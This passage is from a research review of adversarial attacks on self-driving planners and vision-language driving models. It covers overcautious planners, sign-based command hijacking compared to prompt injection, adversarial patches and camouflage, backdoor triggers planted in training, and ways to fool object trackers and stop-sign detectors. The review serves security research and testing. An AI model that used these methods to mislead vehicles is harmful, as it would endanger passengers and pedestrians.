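An attacker in a nearby car could also cause hard braking by swerving at the victim. With a computed path, the attacker stays in lane and appears blameless, but has to forecast the surrounding traffic and follow the path precisely, probably with software steering the car. Both studies demonstrated the effect on driving only in simulation.

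### Harmless objects that stop a cautious planner

Some planners are so cautious that an attacker can stop them with objects that don't block their path. *Too Afraid to Drive* (Wan, Shen et al., 2022) introduces PlanFuzz, a tool for finding such flaws, and tests it on the planners in Apollo 3.0, Apollo 5.0 and Autoware, which all follow hand-written rules. PlanFuzz gives the planner the true position and size of every object, so perception errors can't explain the results.

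PlanFuzz identifies unreasonable stops using planning invariants, rules written by Wan and colleagues that work much like metamorphic relations. One requires a car following its lane to keep going if every static object is outside the lane. The tool adds objects that meet a rule's condition, then searches for arrangements that make the planner stop anyway.

The planner's output of "drive" or "stop" gives PlanFuzz's search little guidance, so the tool also uses the comparisons inside the planner's code. For example, if the code treats a lane as blocked when the free gap is narrower than the car, the difference between the two widths shows how close the planner is to stopping. Replacing this guidance with random sampling made the search 4.5 times slower on average. A general-purpose testing tool found none of the flaws in 24 hours.

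PlanFuzz found nine:

| Planner | Manoeuvre | Object or road user | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | Following a lane | Static objects beside the lane | Permanent stop |
| Apollo | Changing lanes | Car following behind | Lane change abandoned |
| Apollo | Using the oncoming lane to pass a vehicle that blocks the road | Another vehicle or object in front of the blocking vehicle | Permanent stop |
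| Apollo | Using the oncoming lane to pass a vehicle that blocks the road | Static object off the road | Permanent stop |
| Apollo | Crossing at traffic lights | Pedestrian standing off the road | Permanent stop |
| Apollo | Crossing at traffic lights | Pedestrian leaving the intersection | Emergency stop, possibly permanent |
| Apollo | Crossing at a stop sign | Parked bicycle off the road | Permanent stop |
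| Autoware | Following a lane | Static objects beside the lane | Permanent stop |
| Autoware | Following a lane | Car moving in another lane | Emergency stop |

All seven Apollo flaws were in both versions tested, and the team confirmed that they remained in Apollo 6.0.

The lane-following flaw in Apollo 5.0 can make the planner treat an empty lane as blocked. The planner keeps 0.4 metres from every static object, whatever the car's speed. If objects stand just outside both edges of a 2.7-metre lane, it counts only 2.7 − 2 × 0.4 = 1.9 metres as free, which is less than the 2.11 metres it assumes for the car's width.

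Only one of the nine flaws looks like a programming mistake. Wan and colleagues attribute the other eight to excessive caution, which is harder to fix because a smaller safety margin could cause collisions. They suggest margins that vary with speed and other factors.

They report no false positives, but this result depends on accepting their rules. Few people would defend waiting forever for a parked bicycle. Slowing for a pedestrian who stands near a crossing is more reasonable, since the pedestrian might step out. The flaw in that case is that the car never moves on.

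In a simulation with the complete Autoware system, the car stopped about 10 metres before two boxes beside an empty lane and was still there 30 minutes later. In an open-loop test, a person drove a real car past a box and a bin beside a marked lane, and the researchers ran Autoware on the lidar recording. In every frame, the planner's output was to stop. These results apply to old, rule-based planners. A learned planner doesn't contain the same rules, though it could learn similar behaviour from cautious driving data.

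### Noise between the modules

An attacker or tester can also alter what one module of a modular system passes to the next, such as a readable list of objects. In *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors*, Sadeghi, Lord and colleagues (2023) looked for small errors in that list that make the planner fail. They tested two planners in CARLA, without access to the planners' internals, and found lists that scored very highly on standard measures of perception quality but still led to planning failures.

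Lists similar to the ones that caused these failures mostly did not cause a failure themselves. Ordinary perception noise would therefore rarely trigger one by chance, and an attacker would need precise control over the list to cause one.

In an end-to-end planner such as UniAD, the attack adds a noise array to each set of learned features that passes between modules:

$$q_i^{adv}=q_i+n_i,\qquad \|n_i\|\le\xi_i$$

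where $q_i$ is what module $i$ passes on and $\xi_i$ limits the size of the noise $n_i$. Gradients from the final path show how to change all the noise arrays together. The work on module-wise training by Zhang, Wang and colleagues injects such noise during training to make the planner more robust.

To inject noise into the features passed between modules, an attacker would need the model, or a close copy, to compute the noise, and would have to overwrite the features in the driving computer's memory while the car is moving. Anyone who can do that could presumably overwrite the planned path instead. A sticker or projected image can change the features only to values that some camera image can produce, while injected noise has no such restriction. Success with injected noise therefore shows which modules are sensitive, but it doesn't show what an outsider could do to the car.

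The pixel attack by Bouzidi and colleagues needs less access because it alters only the camera image. It consistently did more damage than attacks that simply changed the model's internal features as much as possible, so the largest internal change doesn't necessarily produce the most dangerous path.

### Collisions that no driver could avoid

A search that rewards collisions will find some that the planner could not have avoided, and these reveal nothing about its quality. A car travelling at 15 metres per second needs about 29 metres to stop, covering 15 metres during a one-second reaction and another 14 while braking at 8 metres per second squared. If another car pulls out and stops 15 metres ahead, a driver with that reaction time and no room to swerve will hit it.

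To count a collision as a planning failure, a tester should show that a safe path existed. If the other car follows path $a$, and $E$ is the set of paths the tested car could drive after a reaction delay, the condition is

$$\max_{e\in E}\;\min_t\;\mathrm{dist}\big(e(t),a(t)\big)\ge d_{\min}.$$

Seyam and colleagues apply a filter of this kind to the scenes they generate. For each attack, a solver looks for a path that stays on the road, avoids all other road users and keeps to the route. If no path clears the attacking car by 4 metres after a one-second delay, they reject the scene. The filter removed 15% of the attacks.

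The filter can be too strict or too lenient. A car that passes 2 metres from the attacker has avoided the crash, so requiring 4 metres may reject scenes that a good driver would survive. But the solver is given the attacker's whole path in advance, so it may find an escape that a driver would have had no reason to choose in time.

Other methods use different evidence that a safe path existed. The Challenger benchmark, as Seyam and colleagues describe it, discards scenes that the car in the original recording couldn't have driven through safely. *Perception-Guided Fuzzing for Simulated Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Pham, Yang and Yang, 2024) cites work by Calo and colleagues that searched for avoidable collisions caused by a commercial system's planner.

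Planning a safe path is harder if the attacking car reacts to the tested car. In *One Diffusion Model, Two Roles* (2026), a generative model controls the adversary while an independent planner drives the tested car, and each responds to the other in closed loop. A path that avoids the adversary's original movements may become unsafe, because the adversary can change course to follow the tested car. A fair test therefore has to limit how aggressively the adversary may drive. *End-to-end Conditional Diffusion for Realistic and Controllable Visual Traffic Scenario Generation* (2026) describes a milder adversary that drives plausibly most of the time and gradually steers towards the tested car only when the two are close.

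### Closed-loop results on end-to-end planners

In *Driving in Corner Case*, Geng, Du and colleagues (2025) tested two end-to-end planners, UniAD and VAD, on 500 traffic segments from Waymo's public data. They first recorded how the planner drove each segment in normal traffic, then selected a path for one other car from 32 realistic candidates and ran the segment again. UniAD completed 86.7% of segments without the adversarial car and 39.8% with it, while VAD fell from 80.6% to 40.8%.

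Some of those collisions may have been unavoidable. Geng and colleagues do not describe filtering them out, and their scoring favours paths that hit the tested car earlier, which leave it less time to react. The scoring also rewards likely and smooth paths, which should exclude some extreme cases.

Better perception might have prevented some of the crashes. The planners received artificially generated images, on which UniAD's object-detection score was 18.5, compared with 37.9 on real images. Image quality alone can't explain why the planners did worse with an adversary, because the runs without one also used generated images.

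The NeuroNCAP experiments by Seyam and colleagues are stronger evidence of planning failures. DiffusionDrive collided in 37.5% of runs and SparseDrive, a similar planner, in 28.0%. Retraining only the planning layers, using 50 generated scenes for each planner, reduced these rates to 19.2% and 12.2%. Since perception stayed the same, a better response to the same detections could evidently have prevented about half of the collisions.

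To generate those scenes, the team copied each planner's planning layers and gave them true object positions instead of images. This let the team use gradients to adjust the attacking car's acceleration and steering without rendering video at every step. The original planners hit the attacker in 26 of the 50 scenes made for DiffusionDrive and 32 of the 50 made for SparseDrive, although every scene had a known way to avoid the collision. The attacks on DiffusionDrive were mostly cars cutting in, while SparseDrive was also vulnerable to oncoming cars and cars braking in front.

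The collision rates are less certain than the improvements. *CriticalScenes* (2026) reports that SparseDrive collided in 52.7% of NeuroNCAP runs before retraining, nearly twice the rate that Seyam and colleagues measured. Both papers appear to weight the three scenario types equally, so the difference probably comes from the planner's settings or how each team ran the test.

Retraining also improved UniAD's planned paths much more than its closed-loop driving. *CriticalScenes* retrained UniAD and reduced the average distance between its planned and reference paths after three seconds from 16.8 metres to 2.0 in generated critical scenes. But when UniAD drove the car in NeuroNCAP, its collision rate fell only from 66.7% to 65.2%.

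## Driving models that use language

A vision-language driving model can read the words on a sign, so an attacker can try to control it with written instructions. Eykholt and colleagues put stickers on a stop sign so that a classifier would misread it. An attack with written instructions instead relies on the model reading the sign correctly and following it.

This weakness comes from the way these models combine their inputs:

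$$y = f_l\big(f_v(I),\, f_t(p)\big)$$

One network, $f_v$, turns the camera image $I$ into a list of vectors. Another, $f_t$, does the same with the developer's written instruction, or prompt, $p$. A language model $f_l$ then produces the answer $y$ from both lists. Nothing in this structure makes the model treat the prompt as instructions and words in the image as part of the scene, so the model has to learn the difference. Chatbots have the same problem with prompt injection, in which someone inserts commands into the text a chatbot processes.

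Developers can't simply make a car ignore text, because it has to obey stop signs and the temporary signs that road workers hold up.

### Wording and appearance

In *CHAI* ("command hijacking against embodied AI"), Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) from UC Santa Cruz and Johns Hopkins University developed a method for finding signs that the model follows as commands. They assume an attacker who can show a sign to the vehicle's camera, knows the prompt and can query the model, but has no access to the model's internals.

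A sign with a suitable command often fails. In one scene, pedestrians were on a crossing and the model correctly chose to stop despite a sign with the word "Proceed". When the researchers changed only the sign's colours, the model chose to proceed. CHAI therefore searches for the wording $w$ and the appearance $\theta$ that work on as many images as possible:

$$\max_{w,\theta}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[f(p,\,g(I_i;w,\theta)) = y_i^{t}\big]$$

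Here $g$ adds the sign to image $I_i$, $y_i^t$ is the command the attacker wants, and the bracket equals 1 when the model outputs that command.

There are far too many possible phrases to try them all, so the search has two stages:

1. A separate language model proposes short commands, learns which ones worked, and proposes more. This produces a small dictionary of promising phrases.
2. An optimiser samples combinations of phrase and colours, keeps the ones that score best, and samples more like them.

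For driving, the team used the questions from DriveLM, a system that asks a model about the scene step by step before asking for an action. They put these questions, along with real street photographs, to two general-purpose models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and the smaller, open InternVL2.5 8B. The attack succeeded 81.8% of the time against GPT-4o and 54.7% against InternVL.

Both stages contributed to the attack's success. With GPT-4o, the full method made the car proceed 84% of the time, compared with 66% when the colours were plain and 58% when the phrase was picked at random from the dictionary. In a test where a drone had to choose a safe roof to land on, plain colours cut the attack's success rate from 73% to 26%. Nobody knows why appearance matters so much. Alvaro Cardenas, one of the project's leaders, calls such models a black box in UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text in the physical world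 can hijack AI-enabled robots* (2026).

The signs also worked in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English, which could make them less obvious to some passers-by. In one example, GPT-4o recommended a left turn even though the scene contained a real stop sign.

### Differences between models, and a robot car in a hallway

To test the attack physically, Burbano and colleagues printed signs and used a small robot car in a university hallway. A second robot blocked its path, so the right command was to stop. The table shows how often each model gave the attacker's command, including on street photographs that the search had not used:

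| Test | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New street photographs | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Robot car, sign on the obstacle | 4.3% | 87.8% | 17.4% | 54.3% |
| Robot car, sign beside the path | 4.3% | 92.5% | 17.4% | 42.1% |

On the street photographs, InternVL output the attacker's intended command a third of the time even with no sign present. Adding the sign raised that rate by only 18 percentage points, and the error ranges with and without the sign overlap. For GPT-4o, the sign raised the rate by 80 points.

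The researchers attribute the difference to GPT-4o being better at reading text. If they are right, better reading could make a model easier to hijack, unless its developers also teach it which signs to obey. But two models are too few to establish a trend, and both are now old.

The robot-car percentages come from photographs taken by the robot's camera in different positions and lighting. They measure how often the model output the wrong command, not how often the robot crashed. The paper's clearest closed-loop result is for the drone. In simulation, it always landed on the safe roof when there was no sign, but landed on the hazardous roof in 92% of runs when there was one.

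Burbano and colleagues tested only off-the-shelf models and left models trained for driving to future work, so their results don't show how often a sign would hijack a car now on the road. Ismail (2026), in *Research Shows How Self-Driving AI Can Be Hijacked*, asked the industry about this. Mobileye, which supplies driving systems, replied that the attack would matter only if a car relied entirely on one such model for sensing and control. An unnamed source at a self-driving company said no production car was yet controlled solely by a vision-language model.

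Mobileye has an interest in that answer, but the answer is reasonable when a sign directs the car to drive into pedestrians, because a lidar or a separate detector would still register them. It is less convincing when a sign directs the car to turn into an empty one-way street. There is no obstacle to detect, so the car would need a map or some other knowledge of the road to reject the sign. Mobileye does use such knowledge, according to Ismail, who says its system gives less weight to a new sign that other vehicles have ignored.

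Apart from tests on this robot and the tabletop one in LanEvil++, almost all the evidence on vision-language driving models comes from simulators and recorded images.

### Patches without words

An attacker can also use a pattern with no readable text. Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of attack on three models built for driving in *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures*. Dolphins describes the scene in free-form text, OmniDrive adds three-dimensional coordinates to its answers, and LeapVAD lists the critical objects before deciding what to do.

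The attacker can query a model but can't compute its gradients, so the search estimates them. It adds a small random change $\epsilon_i$ to the patch $\theta$, subtracts the same change, and compares the model's answers to the two versions:

$$\nabla_\theta J \approx \frac{1}{N\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[J(\theta+\sigma\epsilon_i)-J(\theta-\sigma\epsilon_i)\big]\,\epsilon_i$$

Here $\sigma$ sets the size of the changes and $N$ is the number of random directions. The loss $J$ measures how far the model's answer is in meaning from a sentence the attacker has chosen. Another network converts both texts to vectors, and $J$ is one minus their cosine similarity. Because $J$ compares only meaning, the same loss works for all three models despite their different output formats. The search also varies the patch's position, brightness and contrast, as in expectation over transformation.

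The team tested two scenes in CARLA. In the first, a car travelling at 30 km/h approaches a pedestrian on a crossing, and a patch on a bus shelter's advertising panel is meant to make the model recommend accelerating. In the second, a car drives at 85 km/h beside a concrete barrier, and a patch on a billboard is meant to make the model recommend turning right, into the barrier.

| Model | Unsafe advice without patch | With patch, crossing | With patch, highway | With patch, combined | Descriptions mentioning the pedestrian, without and with patch |
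|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins | 3.8% | 73.1% | 79.2% | 76.0% | 92.3%, 21.2% |
| OmniDrive | 5.1% | 71.8% | 75.6% | 73.5% | 89.7%, 34.8% |
| LeapVAD | 6.3% | 68.4% | 81.7% | 75.0% | 94.6%, 48.2% |

The errors lasted an average of 6.2 to 7.8 consecutive frames, or roughly three seconds or more, since the frames were half a second apart. Fernandez and colleagues point out that a vote over three to five frames would not have helped. LeapVAD's average of 7.8 frames on the highway is a little odd, because a car at 85 km/h covers the 80 metres over which the billboard is visible in 3.4 seconds, enough for only about seven frames.

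The paper describes these as closed-loop experiments, but it scores the model's recommendation in each frame and gives no collision results. It also lacks an important control, because it compares the patch only with a scene without one and doesn't test how much of the effect an ordinary advertisement or a random pattern would have.

That control matters because the patch is small. Ten metres from the crossing, it spans 5% to 7% of the image's width and less than 1% of its area. Dolphins processes images 336 pixels wide, so the patch would be only about 17 to 24 pixels across. Burbano and colleagues had less success with larger patches in the drone-landing task, even with full access to the general-purpose model LLaVA. A patch covering 5.5% of the image succeeded only 10% of the time, and one covering 64% succeeded only 40% of the time. The models and tasks differ, so both results could be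 right, but the gap is a good reason to repeat the CARLA tests and to try a printed patch. Fernandez and colleagues plan physical tests.

### Does one patch work on several models?

An attacker at the roadside won't usually know which model a passing car uses. Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, therefore computed a patch for each of the three models and tried it on the other two. They define the transfer rate from model $i$ to model $j$ as

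$$T_{ij}=\frac{\mathrm{ASR}_{ij}}{\mathrm{ASR}_{ii}},$$

where $\mathrm{ASR}_{ij}$ is the success rate on model $j$ of a patch computed for model $i$. A rate of 1 means that the patch works equally well on both. They also computed one patch for all three models together. The success rates at the crossing were:

| Patch computed for | On Dolphins | On OmniDrive | On LeapVAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins | 76.0% | 58.3% | 62.1% |
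| OmniDrive | 61.7% | 84.4% | 68.5% |
| LeapVAD | 65.2% | 72.1% | 71.7% |
| All three | 64.3% | 69.8% | 63.5% |

The reported transfer rates range from 0.73 to 0.91 at the crossing and are slightly higher on the highway. The LeapVAD patch succeeded 72.1% of the time on OmniDrive and 71.7% on LeapVAD itself, so its transfer rate under the definition should be 1.01, but the paper gives 0.85.

The joint patch, computed for all three models, was less effective against every model than the patch computed for LeapVAD alone. A perfect search would have found a joint patch at least as effective as the LeapVAD one, so the figures for the joint patch probably understate what such an attack could achieve.

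Fernandez and colleagues conclude that patches transfer between models mainly because the models share similar vision encoders, the networks that turn images into vectors. Dolphins and LeapVAD both use encoders based on CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, while OmniDrive uses a variant called EVA-CLIP. This explanation is plausible because a patch that corrupts the vectors disrupts every later step that depends on them. The team also attributes 77% to 82% of each model's vulnerability to its vision encoder, but doesn't explain how it calculated these shares.

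The transfer rates are weak evidence for this conclusion. They average 0.86 between Dolphins and LeapVAD and 0.79 for the pairs that include OmniDrive. Correcting the LeapVAD figure raises the 0.79 to 0.83, which removes more than half of the gap. Each success rate comes from five simulated approaches of 8 to 12 frames, so chance alone could shift it by six points or more. The three models also differ in their language models and in how they connect vision to language. A better test would change only the encoder.

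The attacks transferred far better here than between the planners that Bouzidi and colleagues attacked, perhaps because "accelerate" is one of only a few possible recommendations.

### Camouflage and altered video

An attacker could also cover a whole car with a pattern, which can move around, unlike a patch on a billboard. Kong, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Camouflage Attack on Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, computed such a pattern in simulation. Their search makes the vectors inside the model's vision encoder, and in the layer that passes them to the language model, as different as possible from those for a normal car. Because the search doesn't target a particular answer, the same pattern can disrupt answers to many different questions, which is what "universal" means here.

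On Dolphins, the camouflage succeeded in 78% of planning tests, 56% of prediction tests and 28% of perception tests, an average of 54%. The best earlier camouflage averaged 24%, and a random pattern had no effect.

The simulated camera was 5 or 10 metres away and pointed down at the car at angles of 22.5, 45 or 67.5 degrees. The attack got weaker with distance and at shallower angles. A camera behind a windscreen views the car ahead almost horizontally, so the attack might be weaker in traffic than it was on average in these tests. Kong and colleagues acknowledge that the attack works mainly when the attacker has access to the model's internals.

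In *Transferable Spatial Temporal Coherence Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Vision Language Models*, Bin Jahlan, Alhothali and Alhothali (2026) altered recorded video. They first perturbed objects in selected frames, then moving regions, to disrupt consistency between consecutive frames. They computed the changes on substitute models and applied them to three others. On 800 driving videos, the second stage raised the attack's success rate from 33% to 71% for Video-LLaVA and from 45% to 84% for Qwen2.5-VL, both general-purpose models. For Dolphins, the rate stayed at about 46%.

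An attack counted as a "success" if the model's descriptions before and after it shared less than half of their words. By that measure, rewording "the car slows because a pedestrian is crossing" as "the vehicle brakes since someone is crossing" would count as a success, because the two sentences share only 3 of 12 different words. The researchers queried each model once with the original video and once with the altered one, so they didn't measure how much the descriptions vary without an attack. The second stage also made the alterations more visible, and some of its benefit may come simply from adding more noise.

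Bin Jahlan and colleagues suggest that training on driving scenes made Dolphins more robust. Alternatively, Dolphins may describe most drives in similar words, which would keep the overlap high even when an attack changes the meaning.

### Hidden triggers

In a backdoor attack, the attacker corrupts the model during training so that it behaves normally until a chosen trigger appears. *Physical Backdoor Attack can Jeopardize Driving with Vision-Large-Language Models* (2024) describes a dishonest supplier whose model recommends accelerating whenever a football is in the street, perhaps with children running after it. In *Natural Reflection Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Model for Autonomous Driving* (2025), a reflection triggers very long answers, which could delay a decision. *Multimodal Backdoor Attack on VLMs for Autonomous Driving* (2026) combines graffiti with a trigger that works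 across languages. It reports an average success rate of 90% and no false activations, with as little as 2.5% of the training data corrupted. Ordinary tests are unlikely to reveal a backdoor because they probably won't include the trigger.

### Does reasoning in words make driving safer?

Developers use language partly so that a model can work through an unusual scene step by step. Burbano and colleagues think this also makes patches less effective, and that this is partly why their LLaVA patch did so badly. When a patch pushes directly towards a final answer, its effect has to last through several intermediate steps, such as counting the people on each roof. But they didn't test the same patch on the same model with the reasoning switched off, so the weak result could have other causes, including the patch's size.

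The CARLA results give only limited evidence that reasoning helps models resist attacks. LeapVAD lists critical objects and has a slower process for complex reasoning. Under attack, it mentioned the pedestrian more than twice as often as Dolphins, but it still recommended accelerating in 68.4% of frames at the crossing and had the highest failure rate of the three models on the highway.

Mentioning a danger also didn't guarantee safe advice. On the highway with the patch present, LeapVAD's descriptions mentioned the barrier in 52.1% of frames and it recommended turning right in 81.7%, so it did both in at least a third of them. The LanEvil++ tests showed a similar gap between how such models answer questions and how they drive.

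Written orders can make a model's reasoning support an unsafe action. With the printed sign in view, GPT-4o's output included a warning that the robot car might collide with something if it moved forward. The output then cited the sign as evidence that moving forward was safe, and gave the command to proceed.

Reasoning may be more useful to whoever checks the model. A second program could flag the robot's answer because it warned of a collision but said to proceed. Errors caused by the bus-shelter patches would be harder to detect this way. The attacker's target sentence gave a clear road as the reason to accelerate, so the search favored false descriptions as well as bad advice. Dolphins produced fluent descriptions of a clear road that mentioned no pedestrian. These descriptions are consistent with accelerating, so only a comparison with another sensor or a separate detector would reveal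 the mistake.

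## When a wrong output becomes a wrong manoeuvre

An attack has model-level success when one model gives a wrong output, for example when a detector misses a stop sign in a video frame. It has system-level success when the vehicle does something wrong, such as driving over the stop line. Most papers report model-level success as a share of frames. An attack that hides a stop sign in 70% of frames could make every car run the sign, or none of them.

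Suppose a car can detect a stop sign from 45 metres away and needs 15 metres to brake. An attack that hides the sign in every frame until the car is 20 metres away, and in none after that, succeeds over more than half of the approach, but the car still stops in time. Whether the car can stop in time depends on where on the approach the detector misses the sign and whether the misses are consecutive.

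### Getting past the object tracker

In a modular system, the planner works from the object tracker's record of each object, called a track. Trackers are built to ignore brief errors. *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019) describes the two thresholds that do this. The tracker accepts a new object only after $H$ consecutive detections, and deletes an old one only after $R$ consecutive frames without a match. During those frames, a Kalman filter, which combines predictions with noisy measurements, estimates the object's position from its last known velocity. For a camera at 30 frames per second, Jia, Lu and colleagues take $H=6$ (0.2 seconds) and $R=60$ (2 seconds) as standard.

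With those settings, an attack has to hide a tracked object for 60 frames in a row. Jia and colleagues conclude that this requires a success rate above 98%, which no published attack had reached. If frames were independent, a 98.3% success rate would produce 60 straight misses 36% of the time, and a 90% rate would do so about once in 550 attempts. But consecutive frames look alike, so misses cluster, and an attack with a much lower average success rate can still produce a long run of them. Many systems also use a far smaller $R$. Later work uses 6 frames for Apollo and 5 for Autoware, based on those systems' settings.

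An attack can also exploit the tracker instead of outlasting it. In tracker hijacking, a patch removes the real box around a car and creates a similar one slightly to the side. The shift is small enough for the tracker to match the new box to the existing track, so the filter estimates that the car is moving sideways. By the time the attack stops, the track has drifted too far from the real car to match it. The false track then continues for up to $R$ frames, and the real car stays untracked for $H$ frames.

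On 20 recorded clips, hijacking required attacking two to three frames on average. With three attacked frames, it succeeded nearly every time, while hiding the car succeeded at most 25% of the time. These were digital tests that counted an attack as successful if the real car no longer matched any track, which does not necessarily cause a wrong manoeuvre.

The two uses that Jia and colleagues propose also differ in how dangerous they look. When the attack makes a parked car appear to pull out, a two-second phantom could cause hard braking. When it makes the car ahead appear to leave the lane, that car is missing for only 0.2 seconds after the attack ends, and a vehicle closing on it at 5 metres per second gets one metre closer in that time. A smaller $R$ would shorten the phantom but make plain hiding easier, so no single setting protects against both. *SoK* adds that a false track matters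 only if it is close to the vehicle and interacting with it.

A steady drift in a car's detected position over several frames can also reach the planner. In a case from *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion* (2026), a pattern on a car shifted its detected position by 0.42, 0.77 and then 1.16 metres in three consecutive frames. The car was preparing to turn right but appeared to be drifting left, so the planner gave up overtaking it.

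Flooding the tracker with false objects is easier than erasing a real one. In *Adversarial Tracking*, Wu, Chan and colleagues (2026) attacked only the detector, changing each pixel in CARLA footage by up to 8 grey levels. HOTA, a score for how well a tracker detects objects and keeps track of their identities, fell from 53–56% to 15–17% for four trackers using the detector YOLOv3, and to 25–27% for those using YOLOv4. In the worst case there were almost nine errors for every real object. The trackers were largely unaffected in the first frames, before the false detections built up.

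A single universal perturbation also worked, though less well. It mostly produced false birds with YOLOv3 and false chairs with YOLOv4, which a system that tracks only vehicles would discard. The study measured tracking quality rather than driving, so it can't show how many of the other false objects would have made a car brake.

### Stop signs and braking distance

In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) tested three published attacks, RP2, SIB and FTE, on a complete driving system. They printed the altered stop signs, placed them beside a real road, and measured how often four detectors found them in each 5-metre range up to 45 metres away. They then reproduced those detection rates in a simulator, where a tracker, Apollo's planner and openpilot's speed controller drove the car at 25 to 35 mph.

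The attacks hid the stop sign in about 45% of frames on average, but the car never ran the sign. At 30 mph, the car needed about 15 metres to brake. Under the SIB attack, YOLO v3 still detected the sign in 90% of frames between 15 and 20 metres, so the car was already tracking the sign when it had to start braking.

Some of the 45% would have occurred without any attack. RP2 had the highest rate, 71.2% against YOLO v2, but that detector found nothing beyond 20 metres even when the sign was clean. Averaging its clean detection rates in the same way gives a miss rate of 66.4%, so the stickers added about five points.

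To do better, Wang and colleagues changed how the attacker's search samples views of the sign. Earlier searches treated all sizes in the image as equally likely. A sign of width $L$ at distance $D$ appears $s = Lf/D$ pixels wide, where $f$ is the focal length in pixels. For a car at constant speed $v$ with a camera taking $\eta$ frames per second, the number of frames per pixel of size is

$$\frac{dF}{ds} = \frac{\eta L f}{v\,s^2}.$$

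A sign therefore appears around 30 pixels wide in four times as many frames as it appears around 60. The new search, called SysAdv, samples sign sizes in this proportion. It also ignores distances too close for the car to stop or too far for the detector to find even a clean sign, because the result can't change there.

The table shows how often the simulated car ran the sign, over ten runs per setting. It leaves out speeds at which the car didn't reliably stop for a clean sign.

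| Attack and detector | Speed | Original attack | Realistic sizes only | Limited range only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2, YOLO v2 | 25 mph | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| FTE, YOLO v3 | 25 mph | 0% | 0% | 0% | 40% |
| FTE, YOLO v3 | 30 mph | 0% | 0% | 30% | 100% |
| FTE, YOLO v5 | 25 mph | 0% | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| FTE, YOLO v5 | 30 mph | 0% | 0% | 0% | 80% |
| FTE, YOLO v5 | 35 mph | 0% | 30% | 40% | 100% |

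The 10% result also needed an extra smoothing term in the search. Against YOLO v5, the attack hid the sign in only 62% of frames, up from 41%, but at 35 mph the vehicle went from never violating the sign to always violating it. The moderate gain was enough because it came within the critical 15 metres.

The 0% results for the original attacks depend on hard braking. A car's braking distance is $v^2/2a$, where $v$ is its speed and $a$ its deceleration. At 35 mph, this is about 20 metres when braking at 6 metres per second squared, and 36 metres at a gentler 3.4. The longer distance matters because FTE hid the sign from YOLO v5 in 96% of frames at 30 to 35 metres, but in only 12% at 20 to 25. With gentle braking, the original FTE attack made the car run the sign in 20% of runs with Apollo's tracker settings and 50% with Autoware's. A real car would presumably brake harder when it detects a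 sign late.

Attacks involving pedestrians are another exception. An existing attack that prints a pattern on a T-shirt led to collisions in 47% of simulated runs in its original form and in 82% after a redesign. So attacks designed for a single model can cause crashes, even though the stop-sign results suggest this is unlikely.

The simulator dropped detections at random, at the rate measured for each range. On a real road, missed detections cluster, so both the old and new attacks might be more effective there. Wang and colleagues say the effect on real vehicles remains unclear, and their attacks require access to the detector's internals.

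### Thirty tests on commercial cars

The same team and one new colleague then tested the three attacks on four commercially available cars, all 2023 or 2024 models. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) reported the results in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, which appeared at the NDSS security conference in 2025. The four cars are among the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson, but the team withheld which result belongs to which car.

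Car C1 recognised only stop signs, C2 recognised stop signs and speed limits, and C3 and C4 recognised only speed limits, which makes five pairs of car and sign. The researchers couldn't see inside the cars' software, so they computed each of the three attacks on two public detectors, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN, and relied on the attacks transferring to the cars. Five pairs, three attacks and two detectors give 30 combinations.

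They drove each car past each altered sign three times at 5 mph, starting about 50 metres away, on the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons. The attack succeeded if the dashboard failed to display a stop sign before the car passed it, or failed to display a 25 mph limit as the car passed.

Two of the 30 combinations worked against C2's stop-sign recognition in all three runs: RP2 computed on Faster R-CNN and SIB computed on YOLO v5. The other 28 never worked. The success rate was therefore 6.67%, compared with an average transfer rate of 51.6% in the original papers. FTE had the highest original rate, 89.8%, but misled none of the cars. RP2 worked on C2 although its original rate was only 18.9%, so a low rate on research models doesn't mean that a particular car is safe.

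In a separate test, the researchers parked each car, showed it a sign for one or three seconds, and took the sign away. After 20, 40 or 60 seconds, they drove past the place where it had been. C2, C3 and C4 always behaved as if the sign were still there, and cleared it only after passing the spot. C1 never reacted to the missing sign. An ordinary tracker would have deleted the sign within about three seconds.

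This memory makes hiding a sign much harder, because a single detection at any point on the approach defeats the attack. Wang and colleagues suggest it as a major reason for the low success rate. Their results fit that explanation only partly, because the car without memory resisted all six attacks and both successes were against a car with memory. Poor transfer to unfamiliar software could by itself explain most of the failures.

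With three runs per combination, an attack that works a third of the time would fail in all three runs about 30% of the time, so "never worked" doesn't rule out occasional success. The tests covered two types of sign, and success was judged by what the car displayed, not by how it drove. The researchers estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of cars with sign recognition sold in the United States in 2023. That figure counts every car sold by the five brands, though they tested only one model from each of four of those brands.

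### SysHA and SysAA

Wang and colleagues also give formulas for estimating what such a memory does to an attack's success rate. Let $d$ be the distance at which a car can first detect a sign, $v$ its speed, and $t$ the shortest time it needs to store the sign. The approach then contains $m = d/(vt)$ stretches, each long enough to store it. Researchers measure the attack in $n$ stretches of their own choosing, so each measured rate counts $m/n$ times:

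$$\mathrm{SysHA} = \prod_{i=1}^{n}\big(f^{\,i}_{HA}\big)^{\frac{d}{nvt}}, \qquad \mathrm{SysAA} = 1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}\big(1-f^{\,i}_{AA}\big)^{\frac{d}{nvt}}$$

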